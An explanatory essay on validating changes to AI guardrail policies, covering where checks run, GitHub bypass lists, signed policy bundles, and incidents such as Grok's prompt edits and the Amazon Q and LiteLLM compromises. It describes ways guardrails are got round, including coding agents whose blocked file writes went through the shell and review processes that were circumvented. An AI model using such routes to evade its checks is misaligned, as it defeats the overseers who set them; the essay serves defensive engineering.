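# Validating changes to AI guardrail policies where the policies are enforced

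## How guardrail policies change and where a check can run

Companies that offer a language model to customers or staff also limit what it can say and do. A bank may instruct its chatbot to discuss only banking, run a filter that blocks card numbers, and let the chatbot open only the records of the customer it is serving. Engineers call these limits guardrails. A guardrail policy is the set of changeable rules behind them, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), the thresholds of content filters, the permissions that let a model use outside tools, and exemptions for particular users or teams.

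An operator can change most of these rules in minutes, without retraining anything. A policy update, meaning any change to the policy by any route, can therefore loosen a system's restrictions even though the model has not changed since it was last tested. In 2025, for example, changes to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led to inflammatory posts. The usual defence is validation, which means tests that an update must pass before it takes effect. A bypass is any case, intended or not, in which an update takes effect without passing the required tests. How easily a bypass happens depends a good deal on where the tests run.

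### What the policy contains and who edits it

The policy for a plain chat model is mostly text and numbers, such as a prompt, filter settings, and a list of who may use which model. An agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools, so its policy must also cover which tools it may call, with what arguments, and when a person must approve.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, examine what each common part of a policy can enforce. A system prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but cannot prevent it. Tool permissions can block actions, but most implementations ignore what the agent did earlier, so an agent allowed to both read a database and send email can leak the database. Checks that developers write into the agent run inside the agent's process, so an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them. External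 content filters inspect one step at a time. Human approval depends on a further rule that determines when to ask and what the reviewer sees. The system prompt still belongs in the policy, because an edit to it can make forbidden actions more likely.

These parts rarely have a single owner. PayPal routes its staff's and products' use of outside models through one gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers and over 100 models. According to *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026), platform administrators decide which models are in the catalogue and which parts of the company may use them. Business unit administrators can switch a model off for their own unit without approval, but they cannot switch on a model that the platform has locked. Their requests to change a spending cap go to an approval queue unless the platform allows automatic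 approval, and nobody may approve their own request. Each use case also has its own data-protection policy. At least three groups therefore have a legitimate reason to edit some part of the rules routinely.

Software edits policies too. Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents consists of written descriptions of what an agent should accept and refuse. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) explain that a language model drafts the first list of acceptable requests by reading the agent's code, prompts and tools. The guardrail then monitors live traffic without blocking anything, and legitimate requests that the draft missed go into the list. The lists have to keep changing because the agent's prompts, tools and data sources change, and so do the attacks. *VEPA* (2026) treats revision as a permanent loop in which observed failures produce a new version of the policy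 at fixed steps. It warns that a new rule can contradict an existing one, or fix the latest failure but overturn decisions that the old policy got right. Both risks are reasons to test the whole policy after each edit, even a one-line edit.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The refund tool has a cap of $100, and anything larger goes to a person. A separate process, the enforcement point, sits between the agent and the payment system and blocks refunds above the cap. It reads the cap from a database called the policy store.

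This arrangement can fail in two ways. The agent might find a route to the payment system that avoids the enforcement point. Or an employee might type an extra zero into the cap, with no check on the change. The enforcement point would then allow a $900 refund because it matches the policy, and the refund would be paid.

Most published work on agent guardrails is about the first failure. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found access checks that sit in individual tools and do not cover the whole process. When the file tool blocked a write, the same write went through the shell. More generally, Kaptein and colleagues describe compliance as voluntary if the agent calls the policy engine itself and can skip the call, and as enforced only if no action can execute without passing through the engine.

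The second failure can occur even when the first is fully solved. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' tool calls, checks each call with a core whose functions have mathematical proofs. The agent may call the execution interface but may not change the policy. Even so, the monitor cannot enforce a rule that the policy's owners meant to include but left out.

In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sends the actions of many agents through one shared enforcement point. They tested whether new rules take effect there without any change to the agents, prompts or models. The system behaved as intended in 27 of 30 cases. The three failures came from borderline matches, and in each of them the new rule had still reached the enforcement point. This is good evidence that a central policy can change quickly, but the test did not set out to measure whether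 the new rules were right, and a mistaken rule would presumably spread just as fast. Kaptein and colleagues, whose own design also applies policy changes to all agents at once, recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only logs what it would have done.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a checkpoint that nothing can bypass comes from work for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) took the threat to be a legitimate user who writes a hostile program, and proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a table of permissions. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might reach, and each cell lists privileges such as reading or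 writing.

Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that it always run, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody could know that the first two requirements hold. Li and colleagues apply the same criteria to agents and conclude that rules written in a prompt satisfy none of them, and that the monitor must therefore sit outside the model.

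The second requirement matters for policy updates. If the check is suspended for some programs, Anderson reasoned, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. The study's example was a Honeywell machine of the time whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, and the operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

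Anderson's reasoning also applies to the policy store if we treat it as another object and a policy update as a write to it. A backup script that can overwrite the refund cap without validation is then part of the guardrail, and so is the laptop of a database administrator who can do the same, though few organisations would list either in a description of their AI safeguards.

The third requirement is harder to apply to guardrail policies. Validating a policy may mean replaying thousands of conversations through a language model, and nobody can analyse that completely. But the gate, the piece of code that rejects any policy lacking proof that the tests ran and passed, can be small. Anderson's concept also assumes that the system has already identified each user and that physical protection and communications are sound, so it does not cover a gate that accepts a stolen administrator account.

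### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that engineers still cite. One of these, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Someone may restore an old database or start a server from a stale file during these periods, which are easy to forget when mapping the normal route for a policy change.

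Under the same principle, Saltzer and Schroeder wanted scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of a check, because the system must update every remembered result when someone's authority changes. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a tool that intercepts the system calls of coding agents, asks a language model to rule on requests that its preset profile does not cover, then stores the ruling for the rest of the agent's run. An approval can also extend to everything below a given folder. This saves many slow model calls, but if a rule were tightened halfway through a run, the tool would need some way to clear the stored approvals before the new rule could apply to the requests they cover.

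Fail-safe defaults is the principle that access should depend on explicit permission, with refusal as the default. The reason is that people are more likely to notice a mistaken refusal than a mistaken approval. Suppose the refund agent's cap goes missing from the database. If the enforcement point treats a missing cap as zero, customers complain within the hour and someone fixes it. If it treats a missing cap as no limit, refunds go through and nobody has a reason to look. At Uber, however, Pal and colleagues found that a list of permitted requests, used alone, blocked too many legitimate customers, because no one can write down everything a customer might reasonably ask. They combined it with a list of refusals. The principle fits a numeric cap or a tool permission better than it fits open-ended language, and the 1975 paper presents all its principles as warnings, with room for exceptions.

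Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that permissions on data lead to permissions for changing those permissions. Whether someone could ever read a file depends on whether they may read it today, whether they can change the file's access list, whether they can change the list of people who may change it, and so on. For the refund agent, this means checking who can edit the cap, and then who can give people accounts on the admin console.

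### Five places for a check

A policy update on its way into use passes up to five points where software could test it and turn it back.

1. Before merge. The policy is a file in a code repository, and automated tests run on a proposed edit before it joins the main version. PayPal's tests must exercise every policy module that it uses in production.
2. At publication. A release job assembles the approved files into a package, usually with a version number, and a check can examine the assembled whole.
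3. On the write to the policy store. The interface that accepts changes tests each one and rejects those that break the rules, a pattern that Kubernetes, the widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, calls admission control. PayPal's interface scans all active platform policies for conflicts before it accepts a new one, and insists that a monthly cap exceed the weekly cap and the weekly cap the daily one.
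4. When the enforcement point loads the policy. PayPal's gateway refuses to start with an invalid policy. If a new version fails to load while the gateway is running, the last good version stays in force.
5. On each request. The enforcement point applies the loaded policy to live traffic.

The order of these points can vary. At PayPal, the database is the master copy and a background process builds the published package from it, so publication comes after the write. The available points can also change as a system develops. PayPal's catalogue of models and prices began as a version-controlled file, where a merge check would cover every edit. Sasidharan and colleagues then moved it into a database behind a management interface, so adding a model no longer needs a code release. The checks on writing and loading now have to catch what a merge check would have caught. The interface reports the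 saved and enforced versions separately because they can differ for a while after each edit.

Checks at loading can be very simple. Kaptein and colleagues have the policy engine compute a digest of the agent's definition at the start of each task and compare it with the digest on record. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes with any edit. *KYA* (2026) computes one from 18 fields of an agent's definition that bear on policy. A digest shows that something changed but not whether the change was safe, and *KYA* lists changes that it misses: a model provider swapping in a new version, a tool returning different data, and new documents in the collection that the agent searches.

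### Five ways to change a refund cap

The shop's policy normally lives in a repository. A developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge an edit, and after approval a release job packages the policy and sends it to the store through the store's interface. Support managers can also change the cap in an admin console that uses the same interface. In emergencies, such as when a botched delivery has left thousands of people waiting for money, a flag can lift the cap. The enforcement point reads this flag directly from a separate service. A database administrator can edit the stored value by hand. After a failure, the operations team may restore the database from a backup made before the shop lowered the cap from $500 to $100.

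Each of these is a write path, a route an update can take to the store or the enforcement point. The table assumes that the shop has built all five checks, and shows which of them run on a change made through each path.

| Write path | Before merge | At publication | On the write to the store | On loading | On each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Applies the new cap |
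| Admin console | No | No | Yes | Yes | Applies the new cap |
| Emergency flag | No | No | No | Only if the loader also handles flags | Applies the flag |
| Direct database write | No | No | Only if the check runs inside the database | Yes | Applies the new cap |
| Restored backup | Not again; the old version may have passed once | Not again | Only if the restore uses the store's interface | Yes | Applies the old cap |

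The last column barely varies because the enforcement point compares refunds with whatever cap it holds. To stop a $900 refund under a mistaken cap, it would need a second limit, such as a $500 ceiling written into the payment service. That ceiling would also be policy, with its own write paths.

A "yes" means that the check runs, but the check may still miss a bad change. The test before merge can take an hour and replay old customer conversations. A check at loading may have only seconds and runs on every server at once. If it confirms only that the cap is a positive number, a cap of $1,000 passes. The entries for loading are also correct only if the check runs each time the policy reloads. If it runs only at start-up, a direct database write can bypass all of the first four checks and reach a server that has been running for weeks.

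## Review before a change is merged

Only one of the five ways to change the shop's refund cap, the pull request, includes a check before merge. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, lets customers require review by colleagues and automatic tests before any merge. It also lets them exempt chosen people and programs from both.

### How a protected branch works

A repository holds parallel versions of a project, called branches. Developers work on side branches and merge finished work into a main branch, which release jobs usually build from. If an administrator protects the main branch on GitHub, GitHub's servers reject any change that breaks the branch's rules, including one that a developer sends directly from a laptop.

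The most familiar rule requires approval from a set number of people with write access. Suppose the shop requires one approval for the file containing the refund cap. A developer proposes $120, a colleague approves, and the developer then changes the figure to $1,200 and merges it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, two optional settings would prevent this. An administrator can have GitHub cancel earlier approvals when the content changes, or require someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version. GitHub considers cancelling approvals safer if the concern is that someone will secretly add unreviewed content to an approved request.

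An administrator can also require up to 15 teams to approve changes to particular files, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. A change to a prompt could then need approval from both the payments team and the safety team. Listing both teams as the file's "code owners" instead would require approval from only one of them.

An automatic test reports its result on a proposed edit as a status check, and GitHub blocks the merge until every required check passes. But GitHub counts a "skipped" result as a pass, so a safety test that skips an edit does not block the merge. Unless the administrator has specified which app must report a check, anyone with write access can also set its result, so the developer who wrote a new prompt could mark its safety test as passed.

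By default, required checks also make the author bring the side branch up to date with the main version before merging. This helps catch edits that are safe separately but unsafe together, such as one that raises the refund cap and another that removes human approval for large refunds. In busy repositories, a merge queue does the same by testing each request together with those ahead of it.

SLSA is an industry framework for protecting software from tampering. At the top level of its *Source* requirements, two trusted people must review every change to a protected branch. This level is meant for organisations that want to stop any one person from changing their software against the organisation's intent. Even at this level, the stated benefit is only that malicious changes become harder to make.

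### Who can skip the rules

Branch protection does not apply to a repository's administrators by default. They can push an unreviewed prompt straight to the main branch unless someone turns on the setting that removes this exception.

Rulesets, GitHub's alternative to branch protection rules, have an explicit bypass list. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, the list can include administrators, teams, apps, holders of certain roles and GitHub's Dependabot bot. GitHub (2026) has since added individual users, so customers don't need to create a team to exempt one person or service account.

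The options differ in how much of a record they leave. An account with the "always allow" setting can push directly to the branch. An account with the "pull requests only" setting must open a pull request, which leaves a record, but can then merge it without meeting the rules. In September 2025, GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) announced a further option called "exempt", which "silently skips enforcement". An exemption removes both the deliberate act and the prominent audit signals of an ordinary bypass. GitHub suggests it for trusted automation that makes many changes. It seems a poor choice for a repository of guardrail policies, since nobody would get a signal when an exempt account loosened a policy.

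Many requests for exemptions come from tools that cannot work under the rules. GitHub's Copilot coding agent could not sign its commits (saved sets of edits), so it could not work in repositories that required signatures. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) announced that administrators could add the agent to the bypass list. Five months later, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced a change that made this exemption unnecessary, but an administrator who had granted one would presumably have to remember to withdraw it. The exemption may also have been too broad from the start. The bypass list applies to a whole ruleset, so an agent exempted from the signing rule can also skip the review rule if both are in the same ruleset.

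Mintlify, which makes documentation software, asks customers who want automatic merging to add its app to the bypass list of every ruleset that covers the branch they deploy from. The app can then merge its own pull requests without review or status checks. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for help pages. But if a customer keeps its system prompts in the same repository, the exemption also covers the branch they are on.

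Anyone who can edit a ruleset can also edit its bypass list, so Saltzer and Schroeder's point about permissions to change permissions applies here too. A company listing who can change a prompt without review has to include the people who could add themselves to the bypass list. Rulesets are at least easy to monitor, because anyone who can read the repository can view them.

### Grok in 2025

xAI's Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X, and changes to its instructions caused three public incidents between February and July 2025.

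In February, users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk runs xAI, the company that makes Grok. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reverted the change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should, since xAI deliberately let users see the prompt. This did allow users to catch the change, but one employee had been able to change a public product's instructions alone, and the change stayed live until outsiders happened to read it.

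The second incident began at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a picture of a dog, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI reversed the edit and called it unauthorised. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, the company said its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

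xAI did not say who made the change or how it got past review. Someone with bypass rights may have used them, or there may have been a write path that review did not cover. The difference matters, because a shorter bypass list would fix the first problem and do nothing about the second.

The company announced three remedies. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. And a team would monitor Grok around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. Only the added checks could prevent another bypass, and xAI gave no details of them. Monitoring finds a bad change after it has gone live, and so does publication, unless the company publishes each change and waits for comments before using it.

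The third incident came less than eight weeks later, on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to upstream code at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July had unexpectedly restored deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engineers ran experiments, including ablations (removing parts of the instructions to see what changes), to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread. The company removed the old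 code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

If this account is right, nobody set out to edit the prompt in July, but the software change was also a policy update because it put different instructions into effect. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the change. A reviewer could have read the new code carefully and still missed the problem if the old instructions were in a file the update did not touch.

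The July incident also showed how poorly publishing prompts had worked as a remedy. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the independent researcher Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending people was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated the public repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate the updates with each deployment.

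Two days earlier, Willison had searched the published prompts for the cause and settled on a different line. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, xAI had updated the public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison's guess was reasonable given the public information, but xAI's investigation blamed other text. To know which prompt is running, outsiders would need evidence from the servers that run it, such as a signed statement of the digest of the prompt they have loaded.

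Even an accurate copy of the prompt would not explain everything Grok does. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer than before after xAI reverted the February change. It also reported that in tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or other controls on the server. This is weaker evidence than the July mismatch because Grok also draws on posts from X, which change daily.

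### The Amazon Q Developer release

In July 2025 an outsider also got instructions for an AI agent into a release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon Web Services' bulletin *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the failure to the project's build service, whose GitHub token (a credential that lets software act on a repository) had wider permissions than it should have had. The outsider used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

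A syntax error prevented the code from running. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released a clean version. It also withdrew 1.84.0 from distribution, but installed copies still contained the malicious code, so AWS had to ask customers to update. xAI could restore Grok's prompt for everyone at once because the prompt was on its own servers.

At least two controls failed here. The token had write access to the repository that it should not have had, and the release process required only that code be in the repository before shipping it. AWS did not say whether the branch required review. A review rule would have stopped the commit only if it applied to the token, and by default GitHub does not apply such rules to tokens with administrator rights.

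Build and test services are a weak point because they often need credentials to work. GitHub normally requires a person to approve automated workflows before they run on the Copilot agent's changes, partly because those workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. GitHub has made this approval optional for repositories whose maintainers want faster test results (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

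### Would stricter review have been enough?

Review before merging would quite possibly have caught the change behind the February incident. A colleague who read an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk would probably have seen at once how it would look in public. An automatic test might well have missed it, because someone would first have had to think to test for favouritism towards the company's owner. Reviewers know things that are hard to put in a test, such as what is in the news, what the company has promised its customers and why a rule exists. They can also ask the author what problem the edit is meant to solve.

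Reviewers also have time before a change is merged, because no customer is waiting for an answer while the pull request is open. The shop can wait a day for someone who understands refund fraud to review it.

Reading a prompt change is less reliable when harmless-looking words could make a model behave badly. Few reviewers would object to a line asking a chatbot to be engaging, and xAI needed experiments to establish that this line and others like it were to blame for the July posts. The effect of a change also depends on the model. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt change alone could explain the posts, because he thought a similar edit would not make other companies' models espouse Nazism. A reviewer therefore needs to see both the changed lines and test results from the complete prompt on the model that will use it.

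Stricter reading by reviewers would have done little to prevent the other failures. xAI already had a review process for prompts by May, but adding a second reviewer would not have helped if the change never reached the first. The same is true of the Amazon commit if, as seems likely, no reviewer saw it before release.

Stricter review could also close the exceptions, so that administrators and bots have to follow the rules and the live prompt can come only from the protected branch. Under those conditions, a lone employee could not have made the February change, and probably not the May one either. However, the production system would have to enforce the restriction on the live prompt, because GitHub controls only what enters the repository. The shop's other four routes to the refund cap do not pass through GitHub.

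## Signed policies and proof of which policy is running

The shop's hour-long replay test is too slow to run each time a server loads a policy. A digital signature lets the server confirm in milliseconds that this exact policy passed the test, whichever write path delivered it.

### Making an early test binding

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to create one. The shop could use these keys as follows.

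1. The pipeline, meaning the automated jobs that test and package a change, assembles the complete policy and runs the hour-long test on it.
2. If the policy passes, the pipeline computes its digest and signs a short statement containing the digest and the result.
3. The policy and the statement go to the policy store together.
4. Each enforcement point computes the digest of the policy it receives and checks the signature on the statement. It refuses to load the policy unless the digests match and the result is a pass.

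If a database administrator now changes the cap from $100 to $1,000 by hand, the policy's digest changes, no signed statement covers the new digest, and the servers reject the policy. The shop would have to modify the admin console to send each change through the pipeline. Support managers who are used to changing the cap in a minute would then wait an hour, unless the shop wrote a shorter test for changes to a single number. The check won't cover the emergency flag as long as the enforcement point reads the flag from a separate service.

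The shop could instead lock the store so that only the pipeline can write to it. According to SLSA, this works in theory, but such configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right" because people make mistakes and end up with access they should not have. SLSA keeps access control as one layer and adds signed proof about each artifact.

### Open Policy Agent's signed bundles

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine. An application queries OPA about whether to allow an action, and OPA returns a decision based on the rules and data it has loaded. OPA can download these from a web server in packages called bundles, and OPA's *Bundles* explains how to sign them.

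Signing adds a file to the bundle that lists every other file with its digest, and the signature covers this list. OPA computes most digests from a file's exact bytes. For structured data files, it sorts the fields first, so reformatting a file does not invalidate the signature, but changing a value from 100 to 1000 does.

The operator gives OPA the public key separately from the bundle, usually in OPA's own configuration. An attacker who takes over the web server therefore cannot supply a forged bundle with a matching key.

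OPA verifies each downloaded bundle before activating it. It checks the signature, confirms that the bundle contains exactly the listed files, and recomputes each file's digest. Checking the file list catches added files, such as one containing a rule that approves every refund.

If any of these checks fails, OPA keeps using its current bundle and reports the failure through its logs and status interface. A forged update therefore leaves the last known good policy in force. But a server that rejects a genuine update, perhaps after a change of keys, also keeps using the old policy, so someone has to watch those reports.

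The protection has several gaps. If the configuration does not require a signature, OPA activates an unsigned bundle without any check. Delta bundles, which patch data without resending everything, do not support signing, and a refund cap is the sort of value an operator would want to update this way. A bundle can also cover only part of OPA's data, with the rest coming from other sources. If the shop's refund cap comes from one of those sources, the signature protects the rule but not the cap.

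OPA currently allows one signature per bundle. Kubewarden, a policy engine for Kubernetes, lets several people sign the same policy, according to SUSE's *Secure supply chain*. Separate signatures would suit a company that wants its payments and safety teams to each approve a change.

The most serious gap is that OPA accepts old signed bundles. A signature can include the time of signing, but OPA does not use it in verification. When the shop lowered its cap from $500 to $100, the signature on the $500 bundle stayed valid. If an attacker or a colleague restoring a backup put that bundle back on the web server, OPA would accept it.

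### Old, withheld and mixed versions

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for software updates, was designed for this problem. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

- The targets role signs a list of files and their digests.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the versions that belong together.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a small file that identifies the latest snapshot and soon expires.
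- The root role signs the list of keys that all the roles may use.

Signed lists have version numbers, and a client rejects a list with a lower number than one it has already accepted. A server that has loaded version 42, with the $100 cap, will reject version 41. A newly installed server has no record of version 42, but the timestamp file that went with version 41 will have expired, which limits how old a policy the server will accept.

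Expiry also helps when someone blocks an update instead of forging one. Without it, a server that receives no update can't tell whether the policy is unchanged or an attacker is withholding the new one. If the timestamp file expires after an hour, an attacker can hide a tighter cap for at most about an hour before the server can raise an alarm.

Mixed versions are easier to overlook. Suppose the shop publishes the refund cap in one file and the approval rule in another. In March the cap is $500 and a person approves every refund. In April the shop lowers the cap to $100 and drops the approval. A server that combines March's cap with April's approval rule will issue refunds of up to $500 without approval, even though both files have valid signatures. TUF's snapshot prevents this by listing the versions that go together. A single OPA bundle also prevents it, but OPA can load several bundles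 and does not guarantee the order in which they load.

TUF makes it harder to return to an older policy after a bad release, because the shop has to sign the old content again under a higher version number. The timestamp key also has to be online all the time, which makes it easier to steal. A thief with only that key could hold back updates but could not sign a new policy. The root keys can stay offline, and the owners can require several people to use them together to replace a stolen key.

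### What SLSA and in-toto attestations record

A signature alone doesn't show what the signer checked. By convention, a team can treat it as evidence that the policy passed its checks, provided that only the pipeline has the key and it signs only policies that pass. An attestation explicitly records what the signer checked.

The format usually comes from in-toto, an open framework for verifiable claims about how people produced a piece of software. In in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each claim has a type and is tied to an artifact, which is listed with its digest. SLSA specifies what certain claims must contain. Its version 1.2, released in November 2025, covers source code and builds, while tracks for build environments and dependencies were still in development (SLSA, 2025). SLSA is designed mainly for software, but its definition of an artifact includes any fixed piece of data,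 so a policy package qualifies.

Four kinds of attestation would be useful to the shop.

| Attestation | What it records | Example for the refund policy |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA source attestation | How a revision came about, including whether it met the review rules | Two people reviewed the commit that set the cap to $100 |
| SLSA build provenance | The output's digest, the build platform, the outside parameters and the known inputs | The release service built package 42 from that commit |
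| in-toto test result | The overall result, the configuration, and which tests passed, gave warnings or failed | The replay test passed |
| SLSA verification summary | A verifier's decision, its time, and the rules behind it | The verifier accepted package 42 under the shop's release rules |

Provenance is useful only if someone compares it with what they expected. Build parameters can include the repository to build from, so someone could ask the official build service to package a private copy with a $1,000 cap. The provenance would accurately name the wrong repository. SLSA therefore requires verifiers to check parameters that come from outside the platform, and advises them to reject any they do not recognise.

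An enforcement point doesn't have to do all this itself. SLSA's *Verification summary* describes how a trusted verifier examines the other attestations and signs one result, PASSED or FAILED, for the artifact's digest. The signed summary also identifies the acceptance rules, which SLSA calls the "policy" (not the guardrail policy under test). If the organization later finds that its rules were too weak, it can look up every package it accepted under them. In-toto has since added another attestation type, the Simple Verification Result, in version 1.2.0, according to release notes that GitLab reproduces.

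The test result for a guardrail policy should also identify the model, because a prompt's effect depends on which model receives it. In-toto's test-result format has a configuration field where the team could record the model version. The enforcement point could then reject a prompt that had passed its tests only with an earlier version.

### Google's check at deployment

Google runs its services on a cluster system called Borg, and a check called Binary Authorization for Borg controls which programs can run there. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, the check applies to every service on Borg and ensures that someone has reviewed and approved production software before deployment. Google's main concern is insider risk. An engineer who is allowed to start programs on Borg should not be able to run code that no colleague has seen. Google later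 put the key ideas into SLSA.

Google (2019) described the deployment check as verifying configuration as well as code. Much of a guardrail policy is configuration, so in principle the same check could cover it. But if a service reads its refund cap from a database after it starts, the deployment check doesn't cover the cap. The program that loads the cap would need its own check.

Kosli, which sells compliance software, lists three approaches that Google has specified: auditing deployments without blocking them, blocking those that break the rules, and continuously verifying what is already running. Continuous verification could catch a program that met the rules when it started but would fail today's stricter rules.

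Google Cloud first used Binary Authorization, the version it sells to customers, in a monitoring-only mode. This revealed existing problems such as outdated software, but the operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now typically starts new projects with enforcement on. Unlike a new project, the shop has existing workflows that enforcement could break, so it would probably still want to monitor for a week or two first, to find any forgotten script that writes to the policy store.

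### LiteLLM's unofficial releases

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that applications use to call models from many companies, so a deployer might well run its guardrails there. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public index where Python developers get packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports initial evidence that the attacker bypassed the official release workflows and uploaded the packages directly. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its GitHub repository.

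PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the releases to an API token that leaked through a compromised version of Trivy, which LiteLLM used to scan its pipeline for security problems. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from machines that installed it. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs took the newest version by default. Users of the official Docker image were not affected because its build specified exact versions of its dependencies.

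These releases were never in the repository, so reviewers could not have caught them there, but a check at installation could have. PyPI's attestations let users detect a release that did not come through the usual workflow. However, LiteLLM did not adopt the publishing method that provides attestations until after the attack. Its earlier releases had none, so a missing attestation would not have looked suspicious.

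LiteLLM then checked its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 by hand, which a deployment check would do automatically. It downloaded them, computed their digests, compared their contents with the corresponding commits, and found them all clean. According to LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* (2026), an outside firm, Veria Labs, independently reviewed the last 20 versions. The project now signs its Docker images. It recommends that users take the public key from a particular commit, which nobody can alter, instead of from a release tag, whose safety depends on the repository's protection rules.

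A malicious gateway could ignore its guardrail policy even if the deployer had signed it, so the shop has to verify the gateway's code as well as the policy it loads.

### Harmful releases with valid signatures

A signature proves where something came from and that nobody has altered it since. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and those versions had valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reconstructs the attack.

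1. The attacker opened a pull request from a copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code with the privileges of the real one.
2. That code put malicious files in a cache that the official release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the cache. The attacker's code read the workflow's identity token from memory, then used it to publish the packages and sign their attestations.

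The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. The workflow's tests had caught a problem and both release runs failed, but by then the attacker had used the stolen token. A server that checked only who built the package would have accepted it. Also requiring a signed record that the tests passed might have led the server to refuse it, as long as the release job could not sign its own test results.

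SLSA's build levels distinguish these cases. At level 2, a hosted platform signs the provenance. At level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps. Provenance from npm, the JavaScript package registry, meets level 2. According to SLSA, a level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache. Even level 3 guarantees only that the platform faithfully built the package from its source, which may itself be malicious.

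That happened at Red Hat three weeks later. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers used an employee's compromised GitHub account to push commits that bypassed code review. They then triggered the official workflows, which issued valid provenance for at least 32 malicious packages. Requiring source attestations might have stopped these packages, since nobody had reviewed the commits.

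A carelessly run pipeline can do the same without an attacker. If xAI had been signing Grok's prompts automatically in July 2025, its pipeline would presumably have signed the restored instructions. Blocking them would have required a test that the complete restored prompt failed.

### Finding servers with the wrong policy

A server can also become out of date after loading the right policy, if a later update fails or the server comes back from repair with an old disk. Engineers use the term "drift" for such differences between the approved state and the running state.

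Suppose the shop has 1,000 servers, and 20 of them (2%) still apply the old $500 cap. An auditor could look for them by requesting test refunds of $200, which the old policy allows and the new one blocks. If each request goes to a random server, the chance that *n* requests all miss the stale servers is 0.98 to the power *n*. This falls to 0.05 when *n* is ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or about 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 requests for a 95% chance of reaching at least one stale server. If only one server in the thousand is stale, the auditor needs 2,995.

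These figures assume that any request that reaches a stale server will reveal that it is stale. That is true of a numeric cap, but a changed line in a prompt may affect only some answers. If it affects half of them, finding one stale server among the 20 takes 299 requests.

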